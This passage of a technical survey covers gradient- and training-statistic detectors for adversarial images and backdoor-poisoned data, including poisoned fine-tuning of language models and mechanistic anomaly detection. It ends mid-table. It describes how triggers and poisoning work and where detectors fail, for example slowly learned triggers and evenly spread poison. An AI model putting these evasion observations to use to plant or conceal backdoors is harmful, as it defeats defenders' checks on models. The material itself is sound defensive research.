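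Unusual features could also reveal an attack. A photograph of a cat, perturbed so that a classifier labels it "dog", still has many cat features. A layer's gradient depends on its activations as well as on the error, so it may point in an unusual direction for a dog even if the prediction is confident. Dhaliwal and Shintre compared each image's gradient with those of training images, a simplified form of influence function. For 64% of the images perturbed with the longer version of BIM, the closest match was worse than for the original image. That is better than chance but much weaker than the effect of the boundary on DeepFool images.

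### GraN: gradient norms layer by layer

Lust and Condurache (2020), in *GraN*, combined a gradient norm with a slight blur. The detector has five steps.

1. The classifier processes the image, and its top class becomes the stand-in label.
2. A Gaussian filter blurs the image slightly, and the classifier processes the blurred copy.
3. The detector computes the loss of the blurred copy's output against the label from the original image.
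4. A backward pass gives the parameter gradient, and the detector records its L1 norm for each layer.
5. A logistic regression, which weights these norms and converts their sum into a probability, estimates how likely it is that the classifier got the image wrong.

The blur should remove much of the attacker's change. Suppose the classifier assigns "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the attacked image but only 0.2 on the blurred copy. The sum of the last layer's absolute errors then rises from 0.2 to 1.6. GraN thus partly measures whether blurring changes the prediction, which a detector can check without computing a gradient.

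Lust and Condurache tested GraN on classifiers with 5 to 12 layers. Their baseline was LID, a 2018 detector that uses distances between activations to estimate how many dimensions the activations fill around an input. The JSMA attack changes the pixels that most influence the classifier's output. Each table cell gives the AUROC for LID, then for GraN.

| Attack | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) |
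|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.000 / 0.995 | 0.992 / 0.988 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| BIM, stops once the class changes | 0.997 / 0.985 | 0.822 / 0.847 | 0.873 / 0.919 |
| BIM, completes all steps | 1.000 / 0.992 | 1.000 / 0.997 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| JSMA | 0.993 / 0.958 | 0.988 / 0.994 | 0.978 / 0.991 |
| C&W | 0.999 / 0.920 | 0.992 / 0.999 | 0.973 / 0.999 |

GraN did worse than LID on digits and slightly better on most attacks on the other two datasets. Lust and Condurache suggest that a digit classifier relies on only a few features, so an attack can change all of them, leaving no evidence of the correct class. More complex images have other features that still indicate the correct class.

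The two BIM rows seem to contradict the boundary argument, because GraN was better at catching the version that pushes images further past the boundary. This is probably because the logistic regression learns from examples of each attack, so it can learn to flag unusually small gradients if the attack produces them. A detector trained on DeepFool could instead learn to flag large gradients and then miss high-confidence attacks. The results don't show whether this happens, because Lust and Condurache trained a separate regression for each attack and tested it on new images from the same attack.

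The same is true of their larger follow-up, *Efficient detection of adversarial, out-of-distribution and other misclassified samples* (2021), which leaves unknown types of anomaly to future work. It covered a 100-layer DenseNet and a 30-layer ResNet, three image datasets and four attacks. GraN's mean AUROC was 0.941, compared with 0.938 for the Mahalanobis score and 0.897 for LID. The blur helped most against DeepFool and C&W, whose changes are small enough for a light filter to remove.

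The stronger argument for GraN is that it adds little computation and few parameters. On a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, it added 0.01 seconds per image for the ResNet and 0.04 for the DenseNet. The Mahalanobis score took 0.02 and 0.07 seconds, and LID took 0.02 for both. GraN needs at most a few hundred extra parameters, while the other two need tens or hundreds of thousands.

Lust and Condurache tested whether the gradient adds anything to the blur by running a baseline that used only the change in the predicted class's probability after blurring. The baseline's mean AUROC was 0.761, compared with 0.892 for GraN. They made this comparison on noisy images and ordinary mistakes, not on attacks, so it is still unclear how much of GraN's success against attacks comes from the gradient.

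### Confounding labels: asking for every class at once

Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a label that marks every class as correct instead of the predicted class, which an attacker controls. This label is one form of what they call a "confounding label", a combination of classes that the network never saw in training.

With a separate yes-or-no loss for each class and a target of "yes" for all of them, the error for a class is its predicted probability minus 1, up to a constant factor. If a ten-class network assigns a probability near 1 to one class and near 0 to the rest, the error is close to 0 for that class and close to −1 for the other nine. The gradient therefore mostly measures how far the network would have to change to predict the other nine classes as well. Raising the network's confidence in a wrong class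 barely affects this, so the gradient does not vanish as it does when the predicted class is used as the label.

The detector records the squared L2 norm of the gradient for each set of weights and biases in the network. A small two-layer neural network, trained on normal and adversarial images, then uses these norms to classify an image as normal or adversarial.

A 2023 follow-up by Lee and colleagues uses "purview" to mean the extra capacity a network would need for an input, and compares different labels. On BIM with 100 steps, the detector's AUROC was 0.962 when the label marked all classes and 0.888 when it marked only the predicted class. On C&W, which Lee and colleagues set to stop at the boundary, marking only the predicted class did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.976 compared with 0.971. Both results fit the boundary argument.

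The follow-up also tested unseen attacks. The table gives AUROCs for an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. IterLL pushes an image toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, the semantic attack uses negatives of photographs, and AutoAttack combines several strong attacks.

| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis | Confounding label, trained on this attack | Trained on BIM only | Trained on PGD only |
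|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.901 | 0.913 |
| BIM | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.962 | – | 0.959 |
| PGD | 0.675 | 0.760 | 0.958 | 0.949 | – |
| C&W | 0.765 | 0.928 | 0.971 | 0.950 | 0.954 |
| IterLL | 0.852 | 0.921 | 0.982 | 0.951 | 0.964 |
| AutoAttack | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.993 | 0.977 | 0.963 |
| Semantic | 0.863 | 0.844 | 0.902 | 0.605 | 0.608 |

A detector trained on one attack transferred well to most of the others, which is better evidence than GraN provides. But those attacks are similar, since they all add small changes computed from gradients. On the semantic attack, which works differently, the AUROC fell to about 0.61, and to 0.58 on a DenseNet.

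The lead over the Mahalanobis score may be overstated. BIM and PGD are very similar attacks, so the Mahalanobis baseline's drop from 1.000 on BIM to 0.760 on PGD suggests that its settings did not suit PGD. Lee and colleagues note that the baseline needs tuning beyond the recommended range. They also appear to have counted every perturbed image as an attack, including those that failed to fool the classifier. The classifier still labelled 68% of the FGSM images correctly, so the detector was partly learning to recognise the perturbation.

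In the 2022 paper, Lee and colleagues argued that gradients are better than activations for detecting attacks. They plotted the norms of both in several layers, and only the gradient norms clearly separated normal from adversarial images. They did not train the same small network on activations, however, so an activation-based detector might work equally well. Neither paper reports a running time, but the method, like GraN, needs a full backward pass for each image.

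### Comparing how images respond to an attack

*Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2021) takes the gradient with respect to the input instead of the parameters. Its detector starts a small new attack on the image it is checking and measures how the network's features change.

1. It makes a second copy of the image with a little random noise.
2. It finds a prototype, which is the most similar normal image, as measured by the network's features, that belongs to the predicted class.
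3. It applies one small FGSM step to each of the three images and records the direction in which the features move. It repeats this for each of the four most likely classes.
4. It measures the angles between the three directions for each class, using outputs from two of the network's last layers.
5. A random forest, which combines the votes of 30 decision trees, classifies the image from these angles.

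The features of a normal image should move in much the same direction with or without added noise, and in a direction similar to those of its prototype. An adversarial image often fails both comparisons. For example, an image perturbed to be classified as a dog may have features close to those of normal dog images, but it started in another class and its path to the decision boundary is different.

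The table gives AUROCs for four classifiers. In cells with two numbers, the first is for a detector trained on the attack being tested and the second is for one trained only on FGSM. ADef bends the image slightly instead of adding noise, and the Boundary attack uses only the classifier's decisions, not its gradients.

| Classifier and data | FGSM | PGD | C&W | ADef | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
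| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.997 / 0.997 | 0.964 / 0.931 | 0.947 / 0.903 | 0.996 / 0.994 |
| GoogleNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.985 / 0.984 | 0.982 / 0.981 | 0.972 / 0.969 | 0.966 / 0.921 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.999 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.997 / 0.996 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.998 / 0.998 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 0.995 | 0.995 / 0.995 | 0.910 / 0.837 | 0.991 / 0.974 | 0.981 / 0.961 |

These are the best results of the three methods on unseen attacks, which were of quite different kinds. The advantage over other detectors depends on the data. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, the best baseline was a median filter, with AUROCs between 0.857 and 0.912. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18, a nearest-neighbour detector that needs no gradient scored 0.937 on ADef and 0.934 on C&W, slightly ahead of the FGSM-trained detector. The nearly perfect ResNet-50 results are surprising, since ImageNet is the harder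 dataset. The reason may be that the attacks on ImageNet could change each pixel by twice as much.

This detector also requires the most computation. Wu, Arora and colleagues state how the computation grows with the number of classes checked but give no time in seconds. Three images and four classes require twelve FGSM steps, each with its own backward pass, while GraN needs only one backward pass. The detector then runs the twelve altered images through the network to measure how their features moved.

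### Successors and detectors that need no attack examples

The closest recent successor, *GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025), uses the gradients of many images together. It estimates the intrinsic dimension of a set of last-layer gradients, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. It adds a new image's gradient to a reference set of normal ones and flags the image if the estimate moves outside its usual range. The paper reports detecting 92.7% to 100% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 85.4% to 95.3% on COCO photographs. Its baselines do not include any of the three earlier gradient methods.

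These figures do not show that the detector would work in deployment, because the published algorithm computes the loss with the true label. Anyone who has the true label can detect a successful attack by checking whether the prediction matches it. The detector also accepts only values between the 10th and 90th percentiles for clean images, so it should flag about 20% of clean images.

Other researchers have tried to avoid training on particular attacks. *AdvCheck* (2023) trains a gradient-based detector on images that the classifier gets wrong because of random noise. In *From Pixels to Trajectory*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) train a detector on normal images alone, so every attack is new to it. They save a copy of the classifier after each pass through the training data, about 100 in all, and run each new image through every copy. They compute the loss from each copy, using the final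 model's prediction as the label. The resulting sequence of losses is a training-dynamics statistic and requires no gradient. The detector compresses the sequence, converts it into frequencies and checks whether the result resembles those from normal images.

With the false-positive rate set to 1%, the detector caught between 96% and 99.8% of adversarial images across seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and STL10, two ten-class image datasets. However, the normal images used for training were all ones the classifier labeled correctly. On STL10 the classifier was right only 77% of the time, and its ordinary mistakes could cause more false alarms. Each check also takes about 100 forward passes.

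Some of the newest detectors don't use the protected classifier. *FeatureLens* (2025) argues that detectors based on a model's internals, including its gradients, remain vulnerable to unseen attacks, and instead uses 51 measurements of the image. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares each image with a set of text prompts, using a separate model that relates images to text. A small neural network then uses the pattern of similarities, but no gradients, to detect adversarial images.

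## Training statistics and gradients for finding poisoned data

A developer who screens training data for poisoned examples has two advantages over the operator of a finished model. Training examples come with labels, so the developer can compute gradients without stand-in labels. The developer can also record how the model responds to each example at every epoch (one full pass through the data). Researchers first collected these training-dynamics statistics to find examples that a model could do without. Using them to find poisoned examples is harder, because models learn some kinds unusually slowly and others unusually fast.

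### Four statistics and their original purpose

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, looked for training images that they could discard without losing accuracy. Their GraNd score is the size of an example's gradient early in training:

GraNd = average of ‖∇L(x, y)‖₂ over several training runs

Here x is the image and y its label, and each run starts from different random weights. The score reflects how much an example can affect a training step. Each step moves the parameters by the sum of the batch's gradients times a step size, so removing one example changes the step's immediate effect on any other example's loss by at most a constant times the removed example's gradient norm. An example with a small gradient therefore has little effect on the model, but a large gradient doesn't guarantee a large effect, because large gradients can cancel out.

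The EL2N score is a cheaper approximation that keeps only the error at the output:

EL2N = average of ‖p − y‖₂ over several training runs

where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is now a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. For the toy classifier's input (2, 1), this norm is 0.14 with the label "cat" and 1.27 with the label "dog". Multiplying by the L2 norm of the input, 2.24, gives the gradient norms, 0.32 and 2.85. In a deep network the two scores agree less exactly. The approximation works when the gradients of the different class scores are roughly at right angles and similar in length, and Paul and colleagues found that it becomes accurate after a few epochs.

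"Deep Learning on a Data Diet" averaged the scores over ten runs and then discarded the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest scores. A new network trained on the other half was as accurate as one trained on the full dataset. EL2N was better than GraNd at identifying which examples to discard, although it needs no backward pass. Similarly, the prediction factor alone often beat the full GradNorm score. The first version of the paper also reported that GraNd worked before any training, but that result came from a software bug, and the corrected version withdraws it.

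Forgetting events are older and need no gradient either. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often a model loses an example it had already learned:

forgetting events = number of times the prediction for x changes from correct to incorrect during training

Models forgot some examples often and others never, and different network architectures tended to forget the same ones. Toneva and colleagues used these forgetting counts to shrink training sets, since a model can be trained without many of the examples it never forgets.

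The fourth statistic uses the gradient with respect to the input. Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker introduced it in *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients* (2020) to rank images by how hard they are to learn:

VoG = average over pixels of the variance, across saved checkpoints, of ∂A/∂xᵢ

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, xᵢ is one pixel, and A is the pre-softmax score of the true or predicted class. If the gradient at a pixel is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 at three checkpoints, that pixel contributes a variance of about 0.03. Some classes have more variable gradients than others, so the final score is normalized within each class by subtracting the class's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

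### Why poisoned examples can score high or low

Mislabelled examples tend to have high EL2N scores. Paul and colleagues found wrong labels among the highest-scoring images, but also unusual members of a class, odd camera angles and strange backgrounds. In one test, they trained on 40% of CIFAR-10 and varied which range of scores to keep. The best range left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images. When they randomised 10% of the labels, the best range left out more of them.

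Backdoored examples often behave in the opposite way. A typical backdoor attack adds the same trigger to many images and gives them all the same label. The trigger is a simple and completely reliable clue to that label, whereas recognising a cat requires many features that vary from one photograph to the next. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, repeating this for each of nine attacks. The average loss fell faster on backdoored images than on clean ones every time, and for six attacks the loss on backdoored images was almost zero after two epochs.

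The table gives invented losses for four images in a ten-class problem, all with the label "cat".

| Image | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Cat from an unusual angle | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Dog with the wrong label | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Ship with a backdoor trigger | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At epoch 5, flagging losses above 3 catches the mislabelled dog, and flagging losses below 0.1 catches the backdoored ship. No single cut-off separates both from the two normal cats, whose losses lie between them. EL2N has the same problem. If all the probability outside the labelled class falls on one other class, the scores at epoch 5 are 1.36 for the dog and 0.014 for the ship.

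A developer could use two cut-offs, but both would produce false alarms. Lowering the upper one to 1.5 would flag the cat from an unusual angle, which has the right label and may be one of the more useful images in the set. The lower one, which flags any loss below 0.15, works only for a short time, because by epoch 20 the ordinary cat has a loss of 0.1 and would be flagged too. Forgetting events are also ambiguous, since a count of zero can mean either that the model learned the example at once or that it never got the example right.

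### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li and colleagues based a defence, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), on the fast drop in loss. They explain that a developer can't just delete the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs, because the curves show averages and some backdoored images still have a high loss at that point. Some attacks succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned images, so missing even a small share can leave the backdoor in place. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the clean images then reach a low loss too.

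ABL therefore changes the training to keep the two groups apart. For the first 20 of 100 epochs it replaces the loss ℓ of each example with

sign(ℓ − 0.5) × ℓ

Training reduces the loss as usual when it is above 0.5, but below 0.5 the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. This keeps the loss on clean images near 0.5. Li and colleagues say that backdoored images don't stay near this threshold because their loss falls so much faster. At epoch 20, ABL isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss.

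The remaining epochs use the isolated images to remove the backdoor. The model trains normally on the other 99% and takes steps that increase the loss on the isolated 1%. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, this means using 500 isolated images to undo the effect of 5,000 poisoned ones. This can work because the poisoned images share a trigger and a target class, so breaking the link between trigger and class on some images also weakens it on the rest.

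Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. Accuracy on clean images was 84.8%, compared with 83.6% without a defence. The most resistant attack still succeeded 29.8% of the time. On a training set with no poisoned images, ABL lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, even though it always isolates 1% of the data. This fixed quota matters more when few images are poisoned. Four of six attacks came close to 100% success with only 0.5% of the images poisoned, and at that rate at least half of the isolated images must be clean.

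ABL did much worse in later tests. Keenan and colleagues compared defences on the BackdoorBench benchmark, using CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. They used a rating from 0 to 1 that rewards a lower attack success rate and penalises lost accuracy, on which a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. ABL averaged 0.551 over seven attacks and scored below 0.5 on four of them. It scored 0.916 against the SSBA attack and 0.124 against TrojanNN.

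The TrojanNN result is surprising, since Li and colleagues had reported that the same attack succeeded only 3.8% of the time against the defence, with good accuracy. A rating of 0.124 is possible only if accuracy on clean images fell by at least 75 percentage points, so the defence must have ruined the classifier. The second stage is a plausible cause, because it keeps raising cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, and this can damage the whole network. The network and the poisoning rate also differed from those in the original test.

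Attacks that models learn slowly are a more basic problem for ABL. Li and colleagues argued that a successful trigger has to be easy to learn, since otherwise the attack would fail or need far more poisoned data. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, tested ABL's isolation step as a detector and found exceptions. With 10% of the data poisoned, the Input-Aware attack, which gives each image its own trigger, succeeded 98% of the time, but ABL found only 0.17% of the poisoned images. The reported rates imply that ABL flagged a tenth of the data, so flagging images at random would have found about 10% of the poisoned ones. The poisoned images must therefore have had higher losses than most clean ones, the reverse of what ABL assumes. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the triggers varying between images and taking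 more epochs to learn.

### ASSET: creating a gap in the losses

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate detector network to respond differently to clean and poisoned examples, rather than relying on a natural difference in learning speed. The method needs a small base set of clean examples (1,000 in the main tests), which can be unlabeled.

The basic version alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the network to make its class scores for the base set as equal as possible. The second adjusts it in the opposite direction on the suspect training data, raising the loss there. The two steps roughly cancel for the clean training data, because it resembles the base set. Only the second step acts on the poisoned examples, so their loss rises. In a ten-class problem, clean images end up with a cross-entropy loss near log 10, or 2.3, which is the loss of a uniform prediction.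 The loss on poisoned images is well above that, so ASSET flags examples with high loss, unlike ABL, which flags those with low loss.

This fails when the network trains long enough to memorise individual images, or when a batch contains so little poison that the second step acts mostly on clean examples. Pan and colleagues therefore added an inner loop in which a small two-layer network learns to tell the base set from each batch of suspect data, using features from a model trained on the poisoned data. Clean images look the same in both sets, so the small network is confident only about the poisoned ones. The second step then raises the loss only on those images.

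ASSET also sets its own threshold. It puts aside the half of the data with the highest losses, fits a bell curve to the rest, and flags any example that is extremely unlikely under that curve. The developer doesn't need to know the poisoning rate, as long as less than half of the data is poisoned.

Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with seven other detectors in 56 attack settings. The performance of most of the others varied greatly with the attack and the poisoning rate, and was poor when the rate was as low as 0.05% or as high as 20%. ASSET was the only one to detect the strongest attack that leaves labels unchanged. Its lead was largest where a model first learns from unlabelled images. There, its average detection rate was 69.3% higher than the best alternative's.

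Yuan and colleagues got very different results when they tested ASSET on CIFAR-10. It found 20% of poisoned images on average and flagged 35% of clean ones. They used a different network from the original work, which they caution may have affected the result. Even so, a developer can't assume that the published detection rates will hold after a change of network.

### Gradient directions within a class

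Another approach examines the data only after a model has been trained on it. In most backdoor attacks, the poisoned images all carry the label of one target class, so that class contains both clean and poisoned images, which have the same label for different reasons. The directions of their gradients may separate the two groups even if their losses are the same.

*Poison as a Cure* (Chan and Ong, 2019) uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Chan and Ong argue that a backdoored network contains some neurons with large weights that respond only to the trigger. These neurons are active on a poisoned image, so the loss is especially sensitive to the trigger's pixels. Individual gradients are too noisy to show this, but the pattern is shared across poisoned images while the noise varies. The method has three steps.

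1. It computes the input gradients of all images in a class and finds the direction in which they vary most. In a poisoned class, this direction looks like the trigger.
2. It projects each image's gradient onto that direction, which gives one number per image. Clean images cluster around zero and poisoned ones elsewhere.
3. It fits two clusters to these numbers. In a clean class the two clusters nearly coincide, so the class whose clusters lie farthest apart is the suspected target.

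The label used to compute the loss matters here too. Chan and Ong got the clearest separation with the original class, for example "ship" when the attacker had put triggers on ships and labelled them "frog". The easiest way to turn the prediction back into "ship" is to change the trigger, so the gradient is concentrated there. With the label "frog", the gradient also reflects real differences between ships and frogs. The method finds the original class by trying each label and keeping the one that gives the largest projections.

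Chan and Ong poisoned 10% of one CIFAR-10 class, which is 1% of the training set. For triggers that covered the image with a faint second picture, their method caught 87.4% to 96.0% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.3% to 2.5% of clean ones. For single-pixel triggers, it caught 84.4% to 100% and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 3.2%. A method that clusters the network's activations caught 6.4% to 96.2% of the images with faint-picture triggers. Chan and Ong's method needed no clean data, but they tested it on only two simple kinds of trigger.

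Yuan and colleagues' own detector, AGPD, uses a third kind of gradient. It takes the gradient of the labelled class's score with respect to a layer's activations and averages it over positions in the image. A backdoored network has to give clean and poisoned images of the target class similar activations, since they get the same prediction. But the images are very different, so Yuan and colleagues expected the gradients for clean images to point in different directions from those for poisoned images.

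AGPD needs at least one trusted image per class as a reference. For each class, it measures the angle between the reference's gradient and every other gradient, and picks the farthest one as a second reference. The spread of the class is the root mean square difference between each image's cosine similarity to the first reference and its similarity to the second.

In a simple case, the gradients of a class's clean images all point in the same direction as the first reference, and those of its poisoned images point in the same direction as the second, at right angles to the first. A clean image then has similarities of 1 and 0 to the two references and a poisoned image has 0 and 1, so every difference is 1 or −1 and the spread is 1. If the farthest gradient in a clean class is only 10 degrees from the first reference, the spread is below 0.05. AGPD flags the classes whose spread is far above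 the median. Within each flagged class, it repeatedly removes the images whose gradients are close to the second reference until the distribution of the remaining images settles.

In this example, the spread would still be 1 if the class contained a single poisoned image. This may help AGPD when poison is scarce, but one unusual clean image could produce the same spread.

The table compares AGPD with three other detectors on CIFAR-10. SCAn uses only activations. Each cell gives the percentage of poisoned images caught, then the percentage of clean images flagged. The poisoning rate was 5% for SIG and CTRL, the attacks that keep the original labels, and 10% for the others.

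| Attack | ABL | ASSET | SCAn | AGPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 89.7 / 1.1 | 3.2 / 47.7 | 96.0 / 0.0 | 90.1 / 0.0 |
| SIG | 90.8 / 5.8 | 0.5 / 32.7 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| CTRL | 90.3 / 5.8 | 67.9 / 51.6 | 0.0 / 5.0 | 99.8 / 0.0 |
| WaNet (warps the image) | 18.9 / 9.1 | 0.6 / 1.2 | 87.4 / 0.1 | 97.8 / 0.3 |
| Input-Aware | 0.2 / 11.0 | 2.8 / 60.1 | 99.2 / 0.5 | 88.3 / 1.1 |
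| BadNets, every class a target | 2.5 / 10.8 | 3.3 / 3.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 97.3 / 0.0 |
| Average of all 12 attacks | 43.5 / 7.1 | 20.3 / 34.6 | 72.8 / 0.6 | 96.7 / 0.2 |

AGPD is the only one of the four methods that did not fail completely on any attack. But its lead over SCAn comes entirely from three attacks on which SCAn caught no poisoned images. On the other nine, SCAn caught 97.1% of poisoned images on average and AGPD caught 96.1%. Two of those three attacks target every class, which leaves no clean classes for comparison, and AGPD then switches to a fixed limit on the spread. That rule may account for much of AGPD's advantage on those two attacks, independently of the gradients.

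The CTRL attack is better evidence for gradients, because its poisoned and clean images are not separated in the activations. Yuan and colleagues also measured how well poisoned and clean images separate within the target class, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the Blended attack, the separation was 0.49 in the activations and 0.70 in their gradients, and three other attacks showed a similar gain. This compares activations and gradients more directly than most of the off-distribution literature does, though it uses the best layer for each.

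These poisoning rates are high. When 10% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned and there is one target class, about half of the images in that class are poisoned. AGPD still caught around 90% of the poisoned images under most attacks when the overall rate was 0.5%, or about one in twenty images in the target class.

### Influence as a filter for fine-tuning data

The methods described so far look for backdoors in image classifiers. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) considers language models fine-tuned to write summaries. The attacker alters some of the summaries in the fine-tuning data to reverse the document's sentiment, add abusive language, change a fact or introduce a demographic bias. The attack uses no trigger, so the model misbehaves on ordinary documents.

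Such pairs are closer to mislabelled examples than to backdoored ones. They contradict what the model learns from the clean pairs, so they should have large gradients and a strong influence. Thota and Nilizadeh fine-tune the model on the suspect data and then estimate each pair's influence on the loss for 1,000 clean documents, using a fast approximation of the inverse Hessian. They keep the 20% of pairs with the largest influence in either direction, then use content checks to choose which of these to flag, such as a sentiment classifier that compares the summary with its document and a safety model that detects abusive language.

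The experiments covered nine models and six datasets, with 10% of the pairs poisoned. Depending on the model and the attack, the top 20% of pairs contained 71% to 86% of the poisoned ones. So 36% to 43% of the selected pairs were poisoned, compared with 10% of all pairs. That concentration is useful, but most of the selected pairs were still clean. Selecting the top 50% instead tripled the false positives.

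After the content checks, 86% to 96% of flagged pairs were poisoned. Thota and Nilizadeh report that the filter found 84% to 94% of the poisoned pairs, but the checks only cover the top 20% of pairs, so this can't be a share of all the poisoned pairs. If it is a share of those that reached the checks, the whole filter found about 60% to 80% of the poisoned pairs and wrongly flagged roughly 0.4% to 1.1% of clean ones.

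Much of the detection depends on the content checks, each of which targets a kind of manipulation the developer has thought of in advance. A developer could also run these checks on the whole dataset without computing influence, to see how much the influence ranking adds. The ranking also depends on the attacker choosing influential examples. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poison evenly over high-, medium- and low-influence examples, the reported detection rate fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

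### What carries over to a deployed model

A new input at deployment has no true label and was not used in training. If the developer saved checkpoints, an operator can still run the input through each one and record how the output changes. Gao and colleagues' detector for adversarial images obtains its sequence of losses this way. This method works better for some statistics than for others.

| Statistic | Can an operator compute it for a new input? |
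|---|---|
| Variance of gradients | Yes, from checkpoints, since the definition already allows the predicted class |
| EL2N and GraNd | Yes, with a stand-in label; averaging over runs requires early checkpoints from several runs |
| Forgetting events | Only in part: checkpoints show when the prediction moved away from the final one, but not whether it was correct |
| ABL's isolated 1% | No, because it is a ranking of the training data |
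| ASSET's loss | Only with the saved detector network and a version of the loss that needs no label |
| AGPD's angles | Yes, from the final model and the saved references, with the predicted class as the label |
| Influence | Yes, from the final model, with a stand-in label and a set of examples to compare with |

Even where a training statistic can be calculated for a new input, it can mean something different than it did in training. Training lowers the loss on a new input only as far as the model generalises, but the model also adjusts to the specific examples it trains on, which lowers their loss further. A threshold set on the training data would therefore be misleading, and the operator would have to set a new one using normal inputs that the model didn't train on.

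The stand-in label also removes the signal from mislabelled examples. These stand out in training because the image and the label conflict, which cannot happen when the label is the model's own prediction. The backdoor signal is more likely to survive. If a new image contains the trigger, the final model predicts the attacker's target class. The loss for that class should already be low at the early checkpoints, because the model learned the trigger before most real features. This would fail for triggers that the model learns slowly, such as Input-Aware, just as ABL does.

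All of this requires access to the checkpoints. A company that downloads a finished model usually has only the final parameters, so it can use only the scores that compare a new input with known examples in that model.

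## Comparing an input with trusted examples to catch backdoor triggers

A company that has only a finished model can still gather a few hundred or a few thousand inputs on which it knows the model behaves normally. A detector can then test whether the model reaches its answer to a new input the same way it does for these trusted inputs. Backdoor triggers are the usual test case, because the model can give a triggered image an ordinary label, such as "airplane", while processing the image abnormally.

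### Anomalies in how a model works

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an output that comes from an unusual process inside the model, even if the output looks normal. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center, whose *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) explains it with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show, and in every trusted case they show the diamond because it is there. In a new case, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The model correctly predicts the same picture, but for a different reason.

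ARC therefore wants to find inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, whether or not the inputs themselves are off-distribution. For example, whether a photograph counts as anomalous depends on whether the model classifies it in the usual way, not on how bizarre it looks.

A backdoored classifier may label one image "airplane" because of its wings and another because of a checkerboard pattern. The researchers who planted the pattern know which is which, so they can check whether a detection method tells the two apart. ARC proposed backdoor detection as a test for this reason, and argued that any working method should be able to pass it.

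### An early test on adversarial images

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) had already used influence functions in a similar way to detect adversarial images, in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*. Their method compares each new image with the training data in two ways. An influence function identifies the training images that most helped the network make its prediction, and a nearest-neighbour search ranks the training images by how close their hidden features are to those of the new image. The most helpful training images are usually also close neighbours of a normal image, but often not of an adversarial one. A logistic regression trained on normal and attacked images uses the helpful images' ranks and distances to decide whether the new image is adversarial.

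On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was between 0.951 and 1.000 on six attacks, and it beat LID and the Mahalanobis score on five of them. It did worse on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, with an AUROC of 0.772 for DeepFool and 0.749 for EAD, a variant of the C&W attack. A detector that used only nearest neighbours did slightly better on EAD, at 0.784. Most of the signal came from the distance to the most helpful images, which alone gave the same AUROC for DeepFool on CIFAR-10 (0.998) as all the ranks and distances together.

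The method needs the whole training set, and it is slow because it estimates the influence of every training image on each new input. To finish their tests, Cohen and colleagues used a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training images. They also tried an attack that took the detector into account, which lowered the detector's accuracy only from 92.0% to 90.8%. But this attack moved the image toward the training images that had helped the *original* prediction, whereas the detector looks up the ones that help the new prediction, so a better-aimed attack might lower accuracy further.

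### How functional attribution works

Keenan and colleagues' method, functional attribution, needs neither the training data nor examples of attacks. It makes many small changes to the model's parameters and checks whether the loss on the new input rises and falls with the losses on trusted examples.

1. The detector labels the new input and each trusted example with the class that the model predicts for it.
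2. It generates a series of slightly perturbed copies of the model.
3. It runs the new input and the trusted examples through every copy and records the losses, which gives one list of losses per input.
4. It computes the correlation between the new input's list and each trusted example's list.
5. It averages these correlations and flags the input if the average is low.

As a formula, the score of an input *x* with predicted class ŷ is

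score(*x*) = average over trusted examples *z* of Corr[ℓ(*z*; w), ℓ(*x*, ŷ; w)]

where ℓ is the loss and the correlation runs over the perturbed parameters w. The table shows made-up losses for three images that a model classifies as airplanes.

| Image | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with the trusted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | – |
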